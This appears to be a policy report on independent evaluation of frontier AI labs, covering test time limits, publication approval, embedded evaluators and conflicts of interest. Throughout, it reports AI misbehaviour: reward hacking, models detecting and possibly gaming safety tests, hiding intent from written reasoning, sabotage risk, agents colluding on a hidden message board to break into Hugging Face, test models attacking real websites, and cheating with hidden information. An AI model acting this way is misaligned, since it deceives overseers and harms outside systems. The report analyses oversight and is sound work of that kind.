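| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| GPT-6 Astra, before September 2026 release | SecureBio | Six days |

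SecureBio therefore had less time with Astra than it had had with a weaker OpenAI model that spring.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains why hurried tests can mislead. It cites a British government test of hacking ability in which the testers let models process ten times as much text while working on a problem. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest setting. An evaluator who has to stop early may therefore report a limit well below what the model can do.

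Scores can also be too high. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about six hours. People need time to read what the model did, even if a computer can run thousands of tests over a weekend.

SecureBio's findings on Astra may still be correct. The more likely problem is that it dropped some questions when it narrowed the assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies have all the bargaining power. An evaluator that insists on 20 days of access may get no access at all.

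### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR had much more time when it reviewed a lab's argument after the model's release. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. People were already using both models, so the review could not delay their launch.

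Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behavior. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would make its written reasoning look more innocent than it was. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may just learn not to write it down.

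This checklist led to the most important correction in the review. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's staff could have found this themselves, but they hadn't before METR asked.

METR agreed with the main conclusion that the risk was low. It had three significant disagreements with the reasoning behind it:

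- Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that a model might keep a bad motive out of its written reasoning by something like instinct, without having to plan the deception.
- METR thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its safety tests as tests and behaved better because of it.
- Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison the training data of its successors. METR suspected that current models might manage it if the company took no precautions.

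METR did not think these problems changed the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable, and the disagreements matter more.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new, so Anthropic fixed many of the original issues before publication. Anthropic also moved towards METR's advice to avoid needless pressure on the reasoning of future models. But no decision to deploy a model depended on the review, and it's hard to know what would have happened if METR had disagreed with the conclusion.

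Anthropic also took the unusual step of giving METR the report with and without its planned redactions and asking it to judge them publicly. METR thought the cuts, mostly technical details about training, struck a reasonable balance between commercial secrecy and openness. METR asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed about the differences between its models, and Anthropic added some explanation. Readers of the public report still cannot see the removed passages, but they can read METR's assessment of them.

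The review was weakest where METR had to trust the company. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. To test the checklist answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers, but a single interview is limited evidence. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of breaches related to sabotage. METR was not able to publish the checklist answers.

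METR published four more of these reviews in 2026, in March, May, October and November, each on a risk report or one section of it. The last two covered a report dated August, so METR's assessments came well after the company's own. A METR employee also spent three weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026 testing some of its internal monitoring, and found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise at OpenAI that autumn had the same format.

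### The gpt-oss recommendations

OpenAI set much narrower limits when it asked METR to review its tests of gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download this open-weight model and train it further, so OpenAI could not rely on safeguards that a user might remove. Before release, it tried to measure how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, and asked METR and others to comment on its methods.

METR made 17 recommendations. Under OpenAI's rules, each one had to concern catastrophic risk, either improve the search for dangerous abilities or add a test, and be possible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could get. An earlier version of the rules also allowed suggestions for reducing the risk. METR did not examine whether OpenAI should release the model's weights, even though OpenAI could not undo the release.

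OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's breakdown adds up to eight, possibly because METR classed one as only partly addressed. OpenAI did best on the six that METR considered urgent, carrying out five. It adopted two of the six proposals for additional tests.

Some of the changes affected the results. ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, had been overestimating performance. METR had asked for more checks on it because an earlier OpenAI model had outscored experts on every biology test except that one. All the models were tested on a corrected version.

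The unfinished recommendation was for OpenAI to state clearly which results would place a model in the "High" category of its safety framework. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not show them to METR or explain how it chose them. METR therefore could not check whether the model had stayed below the thresholds or whether OpenAI had changed them.

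OpenAI asked for a review of its methods instead of a fresh evaluation because few organisations outside the large labs could run such demanding retraining experiments, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). That is a good argument for dividing the work this way, but it doesn't explain why the reviewers' remit left out the decision to release. The reviewers changed how OpenAI tested its model, but there is no sign that they changed what OpenAI did with the model.

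### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to investigate. The team was two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI first gave the team two days to work there and later invited it back twice, for six days in all.

Six days was very little time for the amount of material. The investigators' August report described about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. If three people had divided the messages and files over six days, each would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day.

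So the team gave much of the reading to other AI agents. The team acknowledged in its report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterward that the agents' summaries were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers still lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together.

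This affects some findings more than others. Counting the agents that took part is fairly mechanical, but working out what they wanted is much harder. The outside investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how their test was scored, whereas the usual story is that they were trying to steal the answers. The investigators may be right, but a judgment about motive depends heavily on which messages someone read and how well.

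OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, so it is hard to tell how much of this the public would have learned from OpenAI alone, or whether OpenAI would have written so full a report without outside scrutiny. The outside team's clearest contribution was its account of the limits on the evidence, since OpenAI had less reason to publicize that the independent check on its conduct had depended on unreliable AI summaries.

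OpenAI also restricted the investigation to one week in July, so the team could not examine the warning signs of May and June. The restriction may prove important because California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The investigation can neither confirm nor refute this allegation from the lawsuit.

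### Access in exchange for silence

Labs have sometimes given evaluators good access to a model while keeping tight control over what those evaluators publish. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, its raw chain of thought, and a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post about the results.

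Access to a model's chain of thought can change how evaluators interpret a test result. OpenAI's playbook gives the example of Apollo Research's work on GPT-5.5. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately do badly if a high score might stop its release. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs in 52% of the samples that it suspected a test of its alignment. Without access to that reasoning, evaluators would have reported only the reassuring result.

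Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show that evaluators had to get its written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, whatever an evaluator discovered by using them, and the terms of the contract. An evaluator who found a serious danger in an unreleased model could not warn the public without OpenAI's permission, unless a law or court order required disclosure.

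OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and check accuracy. On the available evidence, it has used this power sparingly. METR says it did not change its conclusions after OpenAI reviewed its posts on GPT-5 and gpt-oss.

METR did make one material edit to the gpt-oss post. It had compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to show how OpenAI had responded to METR's request for clear danger thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats drafts as confidential. OpenAI may apply that rule consistently, but the comparison concerned the one urgent recommendation that it had not fully carried out. Readers know about the removal only because METR added a footnote.

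Anthropic also reviewed METR's text on the sabotage report, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing. METR's informal understanding was that the review was meant to prevent leaks and that Anthropic would not be approving METR's conclusions. But an evaluator who expects a review may choose milder words from the start, which a list of edits would not show.

Evaluators can instead work without the company. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations with no company involvement, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR didn't need permission because the models' weights were open, but it could test them only after their release and could learn little about how the developers had trained them. An evaluator who refuses an American lab's conditions gets no access to its unreleased models.

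### From the September pledge to the November terms

In September 2026 the heads of several labs promised outside evaluators better access. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match him, and spoke of "employee-like access". AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, also links to posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

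The letter's signatories thought that, for the idea to be credible, evaluators should have full editorial control and no significant commercial business with the lab. They also thought labs should admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree publicly with one another or with the company's staff. Evaluators, in their view, should disclose their methods, findings and the access they had.

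GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later, was more specific about the assessment work. It recommended starting with how labs monitor the agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the labs' models are aligned. It also recommended that the assessments be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months and a clear route for raising an urgent concern.

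Apollo Research wanted similar access. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) repeated METR's argument that testing a finished model comes too late, and added that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who can only query a model over the internet cannot find out whether the lab's monitors cover every use of the model, or what staff do when an alarm goes off.

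Anthropic moved first, starting with the consulting firm Accenture, which also has other business with the company, and then giving a METR team employee-like access. The team still sees less than some employees do because Anthropic kept some exceptions, but the company has to say what METR can't see. Anthropic has said it is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

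OpenAI's agreements, by contrast, mostly give evaluators only what they and the company have listed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners on 16 November. Apollo Research and METR had worked with OpenAI before. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The table gives the main terms, taken from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the parts of OpenAI's and Apollo's statements that Mowshowitz quotes.

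| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from during training), monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI can request cuts to confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
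| Transluce | A six-week review, from early December, of whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw reasoning, including at least one internal model; selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | One report, with cuts to non-public information. No results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a later test of its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records for that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
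| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings, to monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons as the work goes on. The main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the most freedom to choose its questions. Within the chosen training run, it sets its own priorities and can change them as it learns more. In the gpt-oss review, by contrast, OpenAI decided in advance which kinds of recommendation would count. METR is also examining training itself, where the problem behind the Hugging Face attack began. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, which had called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

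Transluce is the most open about its limits, and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access during its work, and OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's refusals, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. This lets it screen for security risks and conflicts of interest, which is sensible, but it could also use this power to exclude a researcher who has criticised the company.

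If Transluce objects to a restriction, it can appeal beyond its contact at OpenAI to executives, and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee, which can halt a release, will also receive the unredacted report, giving it information it would otherwise have to get from management. Transluce expects to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's, since its findings are mainly for the company it is examining. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as a fourth independent check.

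The November terms improve on the 2025 contracts in one respect. Under the published excerpts of those contracts, OpenAI could withhold approval from an entire publication. Apollo and Transluce now have editorial control of their reports, subject to OpenAI's cuts, and can explain publicly how the cuts affect what they can conclude. If OpenAI removes something important, readers should at least learn that something is missing.

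### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

OpenAI's main argument for limiting outside evaluators is that they will see some of its most sensitive tools and models. It has long said that deeper access requires strict security, and that it can share confidential information only under nondisclosure agreements. Competitors would benefit if a training method leaked, and anyone who obtained stolen model weights could use them.

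Outside evaluators are a plausible target for thieves, so a lab that shares secrets with several of them has to worry about the security of each one. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive in either case.

GovAI has the same concern but reaches a different conclusion, that an evaluator who works inside the lab can see more, under tighter controls, than one who takes the material elsewhere. Transluce will use OpenAI's devices in OpenAI's offices, which removes much of the risk that someone will steal a model from Transluce. Those precautions make security a weaker reason for keeping evaluators away from ordinary discussions between employees. The remaining worry is that the evaluators will learn a trade secret and repeat it.

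The critics mostly object to how little contact the evaluators will have with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR in November that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator who can see every document on an approved list may still not know what the list leaves out. A few weeks of staff messages could show where engineers think the problems are.

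Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, was harsher, calling Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a truly independent investigation would not leave so many decisions to the company being investigated. It also criticised OpenAI for giving each evaluator different terms.

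OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to go beyond the list of approved employees.

Mowshowitz thinks the four agreements plainly fall short of what Altman promised, though he acknowledges that no one forced OpenAI to admit the partners, and he considers them credible. Nobody has settled how embedding should work, and starting with a pilot is reasonable. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. The accord asks only for independent assessments, a much easier requirement to meet.

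The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the hardest term to defend on security grounds. OpenAI could protect its technical secrets by cutting details, as it can with any other finding, but the ban covers every result about such a model, including a general statement that it behaves dangerously. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the hacking in July. If Transluce found a similar problem in December, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee but would have to leave the problem out of its public report.

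## Financial and personal ties between evaluators and labs

An evaluator with good access and control over the text of its reports may still withhold criticism if it needs the lab's next contract. Any tie that gives the evaluator a reason to favour the lab is a conflict of interest, whether or not the evaluator acts on it. Such ties are hard to avoid because few people can test the most advanced models, and many of those people work for the labs.

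### A small sector with new money

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that outside evaluation drew little attention in the industry until the late summer of 2026, when both the labs and the White House came to rely on a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was that nobody had settled who would pay for the work.

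A few organisations in the field have raised or expect to invest large sums. METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Irregular, a commercial testing company, raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each.

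These figures measure different things. Donors may pay METR over several years, so doubling the $71 million wouldn't give its annual income. Unlike METR's donors, Irregular's investors want a return. All of the sums are small compared with the value of the companies being evaluated. Anthropic, for example, raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion.

Nobody publishes the total that labs pay evaluators. OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors either payment or free use of its models, and that some decline. The terms of its contracts are confidential, so an evaluator might need OpenAI's permission to reveal its fee.

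### How a tie could change a report

| Tie | How it could change a report | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The evaluator softens a finding to keep the client | Publish the fee and its share of the evaluator's income |
| Free computing and model access | The evaluator avoids a quarrel that could cost it the next model | Publish the value of the free use, and any refusal of access |
| Other business with the lab | Managers elsewhere in the firm want a mild report | Bar evaluators from other significant business with the lab |
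| Shared investors or donors | The evaluator fears upsetting a backer who owns part of the lab | Name the backers, the amounts and their stakes in labs |
| Staff who come from a lab or hope to join one | They go easy on old colleagues or a future employer | List past jobs, and require a wait before joining the lab |
| Equity | A harsh report could reduce the value of an evaluator's own shares | Staff sell the shares or stay out of the work |
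| Friendship or marriage | The evaluator accepts a friend's explanation without checking it | Declare the relationship and give the work to someone else |

OpenAI says no payment depends on the result of an assessment. That rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the evaluator still has to think about the next contract, which OpenAI can award to someone else without giving a reason.

Free computing from labs matters more as tests get bigger. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that good tests of hacking skill are becoming too expensive because they use so much computing, and that researchers often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. The thoroughness of a test can therefore depend on how much computing and access the lab provides. More money would remove only part of this dependence, because even an evaluator that pays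 for all its own computing needs the lab's permission to test an unreleased model.

The prospect of a job may tempt researchers more than a fee, because it applies to each of them personally. Hashim writes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics is between $80,000 and $124,000, and that a junior research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. The article compares the labs' hiring of outside experts to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they regulate, and warns that the effect on people's judgment may be too subtle to detect. But a researcher can also impress a lab by finding something its own staff missed, so the prospect of a job doesn't always encourage a mild report.

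If strict rules stopped evaluators from hiring former lab employees, they would lose many of the people who know where to look for problems. METR has struggled to find enough researchers even with its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. A waiting period before evaluators can join a lab they have just examined would do less damage.

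### Accenture inside Anthropic

Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes testing Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Another part of Accenture makes money by helping businesses use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic (2025) announced this arrangement the previous December. The companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and agreed to jointly develop products for industries such as banking and healthcare. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would also use Claude for programming, which Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment ever.

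If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude often hides its mistakes on long tasks, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues at Accenture were selling to banks. A blunt report could cost Accenture sales even if Anthropic accepted all of it. Accenture also has a reason to look for faults, because its clients will complain if Claude fails them, but it could deal with most of those faults privately.

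Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having a second partner makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but gives it a larger stake in the industry's success. Anthropic says Accenture will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture could therefore end up examining two competitors whose products it sells.

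When NPR asked Accenture about the conflict, the firm pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention it. Anthropic did not respond to NPR, but it said in its announcement that it was paying because the work was urgent, and that pooled or government funding should replace this arrangement in the long run. It also said that it remained responsible for the safety of its models, that evaluators would make this easier to verify, and that it would work with others besides Accenture.

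None of this deals with the joint business. The letter on embedded evaluators, published the same day as the announcement, opposed any other significant business between an evaluator and the lab. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out the clash. With 30,000 people training to use Claude, Accenture would have trouble calling the business insignificant. It could reduce the conflict by separating Faculty's evaluators from the consultants who sell Claude, with different managers and no bonuses tied to those sales. The companies may have arranged something like this, but they have not said so publicly.

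### METR's donors and personal links

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It accepts free use of their products, however. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR said that this free use and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It added that it chooses its own research methods.

El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that give METR access. If one of them withdrew access, METR would still have its donors and three other labs to study. An evaluator that depended on fees from a single lab would be much more vulnerable. But METR's reputation depends on seeing models that most people can't, so losing a lab would still hurt its reputation.

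The donors have drawn most of the recent criticism. El Destape names the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, along with groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long worried about AI. Schmidt Sciences co-founder Eric Schmidt used to run Google and invested early in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

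The writer Kevin Bass made the most detailed accusation in a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises the post but does not verify it. Bass alleges that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, owns Anthropic shares that help to fund two philanthropies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Anyone who funds METR and profits from Anthropic would have a reason to want METR to review Anthropic favourably.

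Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife had moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. It estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz confirmed the holding, but said that the couple's foundation owns all the shares and that the couple gets no personal benefit from them.

It is less clear whether money from the shares reached METR. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Good Ventures doesn't name Anthropic in its latest tax filing, but it doesn't name its other private investments either. Even if the money did reach METR, Bass would still have to show that METR expected to lose it after a harsh review, and Protos reports no evidence of that. METR says it takes no money from labs or their executives, but that doesn't rule out money from a lab's other investors. It could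 answer much of the criticism by publishing how much each donor gives and which donors own part of a lab.

Some of the links are personal. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano ran. He had worked at OpenAI and wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he later announced he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, so METR's early circle has ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another of Anthropic's founders.

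That marriage is not evidence of what METR's staff write. It would matter if Karnofsky influenced a grant to METR while he worked at Anthropic, but a donor can prevent this by keeping him out of the decision. Shared beliefs are harder to deal with. People who have known each other for years may agree about which risks matter and which arguments are convincing, and a reviewer with those views could miss a weakness that a stranger would notice. A second evaluator from a different background would help more than another declaration of interests.

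### Irregular and its customers

The labs pay Irregular, whose *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes them as customers but doesn't say how much they pay. Irregular's investors include Sequoia Capital, which has also invested in OpenAI.

Irregular's work attracted attention after models broke into real companies during tests. In one scenario, a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from an invented company. Irregular had unknowingly given the company a name that matched a real website, and had left internet access on. In a few runs, models attacked the real site, extracted passwords and reached a live database. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the same kind of misconfiguration for all three incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems.

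Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations. A company that depends on labs for its income has a reason to accept their deadlines, but the mistakes don't show that Irregular was biased, because a fully independent tester could also pick the wrong name.

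Irregular's handling of the news is the more relevant evidence. It told the developers in late July, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the four labs then made separate announcements. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, and Google confirmed its own in mid-September. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected.

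Irregular later wrote that it had timed its report to follow statements from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* mentions only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so Irregular's report seems to have appeared before Google went public. If so, anyone who relied on the report would have thought the list of labs was complete when Google was missing.

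Irregular had some good reasons to wait. Its customers were still investigating, and it may have had a duty of confidentiality. It says it made sure the affected parties heard about the break-ins and that it fixed the problem before the first public disclosure. But a company that let its customers decide what the public learns and when would behave the same way.

Irregular maintains that the cases were one issue, not materially separate incidents. Constantin largely agrees that this was one problem at one supplier. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause does not make several break-ins a single incident. Both points are reasonable, but Irregular did not say how many companies models broke into.

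Irregular also said the incidents revealed nothing notable about the behavior of any particular model. This suited its customers, though it left more of the blame with Irregular. Anthropic, which was paying Irregular to test its model, was more critical of the model in its own disclosure, saying it went to "extensive lengths" to plant malicious software in a public code library. Irregular may simply have judged the episode differently.

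### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

An undisclosed tie can damage trust even if it never affected the result. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models then solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the work.

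Most readers missed this until January 2025, when a contractor who had worked on the project complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open, but said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch was holding back for independent checks. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

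The secret funding made OpenAI's score harder to interpret. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. The gap could have had innocent causes. OpenAI had released a different version from the one it tested in December and may have allowed the earlier one more computing, and the two tests used different sets of problems. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the benchmark, but people who had just learned about the funding had little reason to trust the company.

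The contributors also complained that they never got to choose whether to write problems for a project that gave a lab privileged access. Some might have refused if the access had been disclosed earlier. Earlier disclosure wouldn't have settled whether the score was fair, because OpenAI would still have had the solutions, but readers would have known from the first day to wait for an independent test.

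### Whether the ties have changed any findings

No public evidence shows an evaluator reversing a conclusion to please a lab. The clearest visible effect of ties to labs is on timing. Irregular decided to let its customers speak first. Accenture's work is too recent for outsiders to judge.

METR has published findings that an evaluator seeking only to please the labs would probably have withheld. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without human knowledge. METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by using hidden information.

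But these findings don't prove that METR is independent. According to Backlist's summary in *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR used. The main conclusion also covered four competitors at once, so it put none of them at a disadvantage. Reporting that one lab was much more dangerous than the other three would be a harder test of METR's willingness to offend.

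Labs can also benefit from criticism. A lab that gives a critical evaluator access looks confident, and any good reviews it later receives are more believable. Bass claims that alarming stories about AI raise the value of Anthropic's shares, and also objects that METR's reviews of the company are too positive. Together, these claims would make both a harsh report and a positive one signs of corruption, so nothing METR wrote could count in its favour.

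We also can't see what evaluators chose to leave out or soften. A lab might not invite an evaluator back after a harsh report, so that evaluator's next report would never be written. The published reports would then come mostly from evaluators the labs were comfortable with, even if every evaluator was honest.

An evaluator's silence is also weak evidence that it depends on the lab. The evaluator may have found nothing wrong, run out of time, or removed a detail that would help an attacker. METR's agreement with Anthropic that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of sabotage could likewise reflect either deference or a correct assessment.

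A better test would be to have evaluators with different ties examine the same thing. Something roughly like this happened in the summer of 2026, when models also misbehaved on the internet during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. The Record notes that the institute named the models, counted the incidents, said when it detected them and promised an independent review. Irregular did none of this. The difference fits the idea that paying customers make an evaluator more cautious, but Irregular's case was also more awkward to report, because it involved break-ins at real companies that might still sue, while the institute had found no harm.

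## Economic models of promises and paid auditors

Too few AI evaluators have had to choose between keeping a client and reporting an awkward finding for anyone to measure what they usually do. Economists have studied the same choice among accountants and credit rating agencies for decades. Their models work out what each party would do if it cared only about its own gains and losses. These models can show which terms penalize honesty and which promises a lab has reason to break, but not how a particular evaluator behaves. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

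### Finding a fault and reporting it

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions.

That chance is the probability that the auditor finds a fault multiplied by the probability that it reports a fault it has found. An AI evaluator that finds 60% of serious faults and reports half of what it finds will report only 30% of them. Even if better access let it find every fault, it would still report only 50%. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra limited what it could find, while a lab's right to approve a publication affects what an evaluator reports.

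Readers can also use the formula to work out how much to trust a clean report. Suppose that one model in five has a serious fault and that the evaluator never raises a false alarm. A clean report from the evaluator above lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 15%. If the evaluator found 90% of faults and reported 90% of those, a clean report would lower the chance to under 5%. Readers have to guess which kind of evaluator wrote the report. They can learn something about its ability to find faults if it discloses how much time and access it had, but it won't disclose that it has withheld a fault.

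### When silence pays

DeAngelo also explained why an auditor might find a fault and say nothing. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out the argument in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor learns a client's systems during the first audit, so later audits cost less. Competing firms therefore bid below cost for the first year and expect to recover the money afterward. Once a firm has won the contract, the client can threaten to leave, which would cost the firm the profits from those later years.

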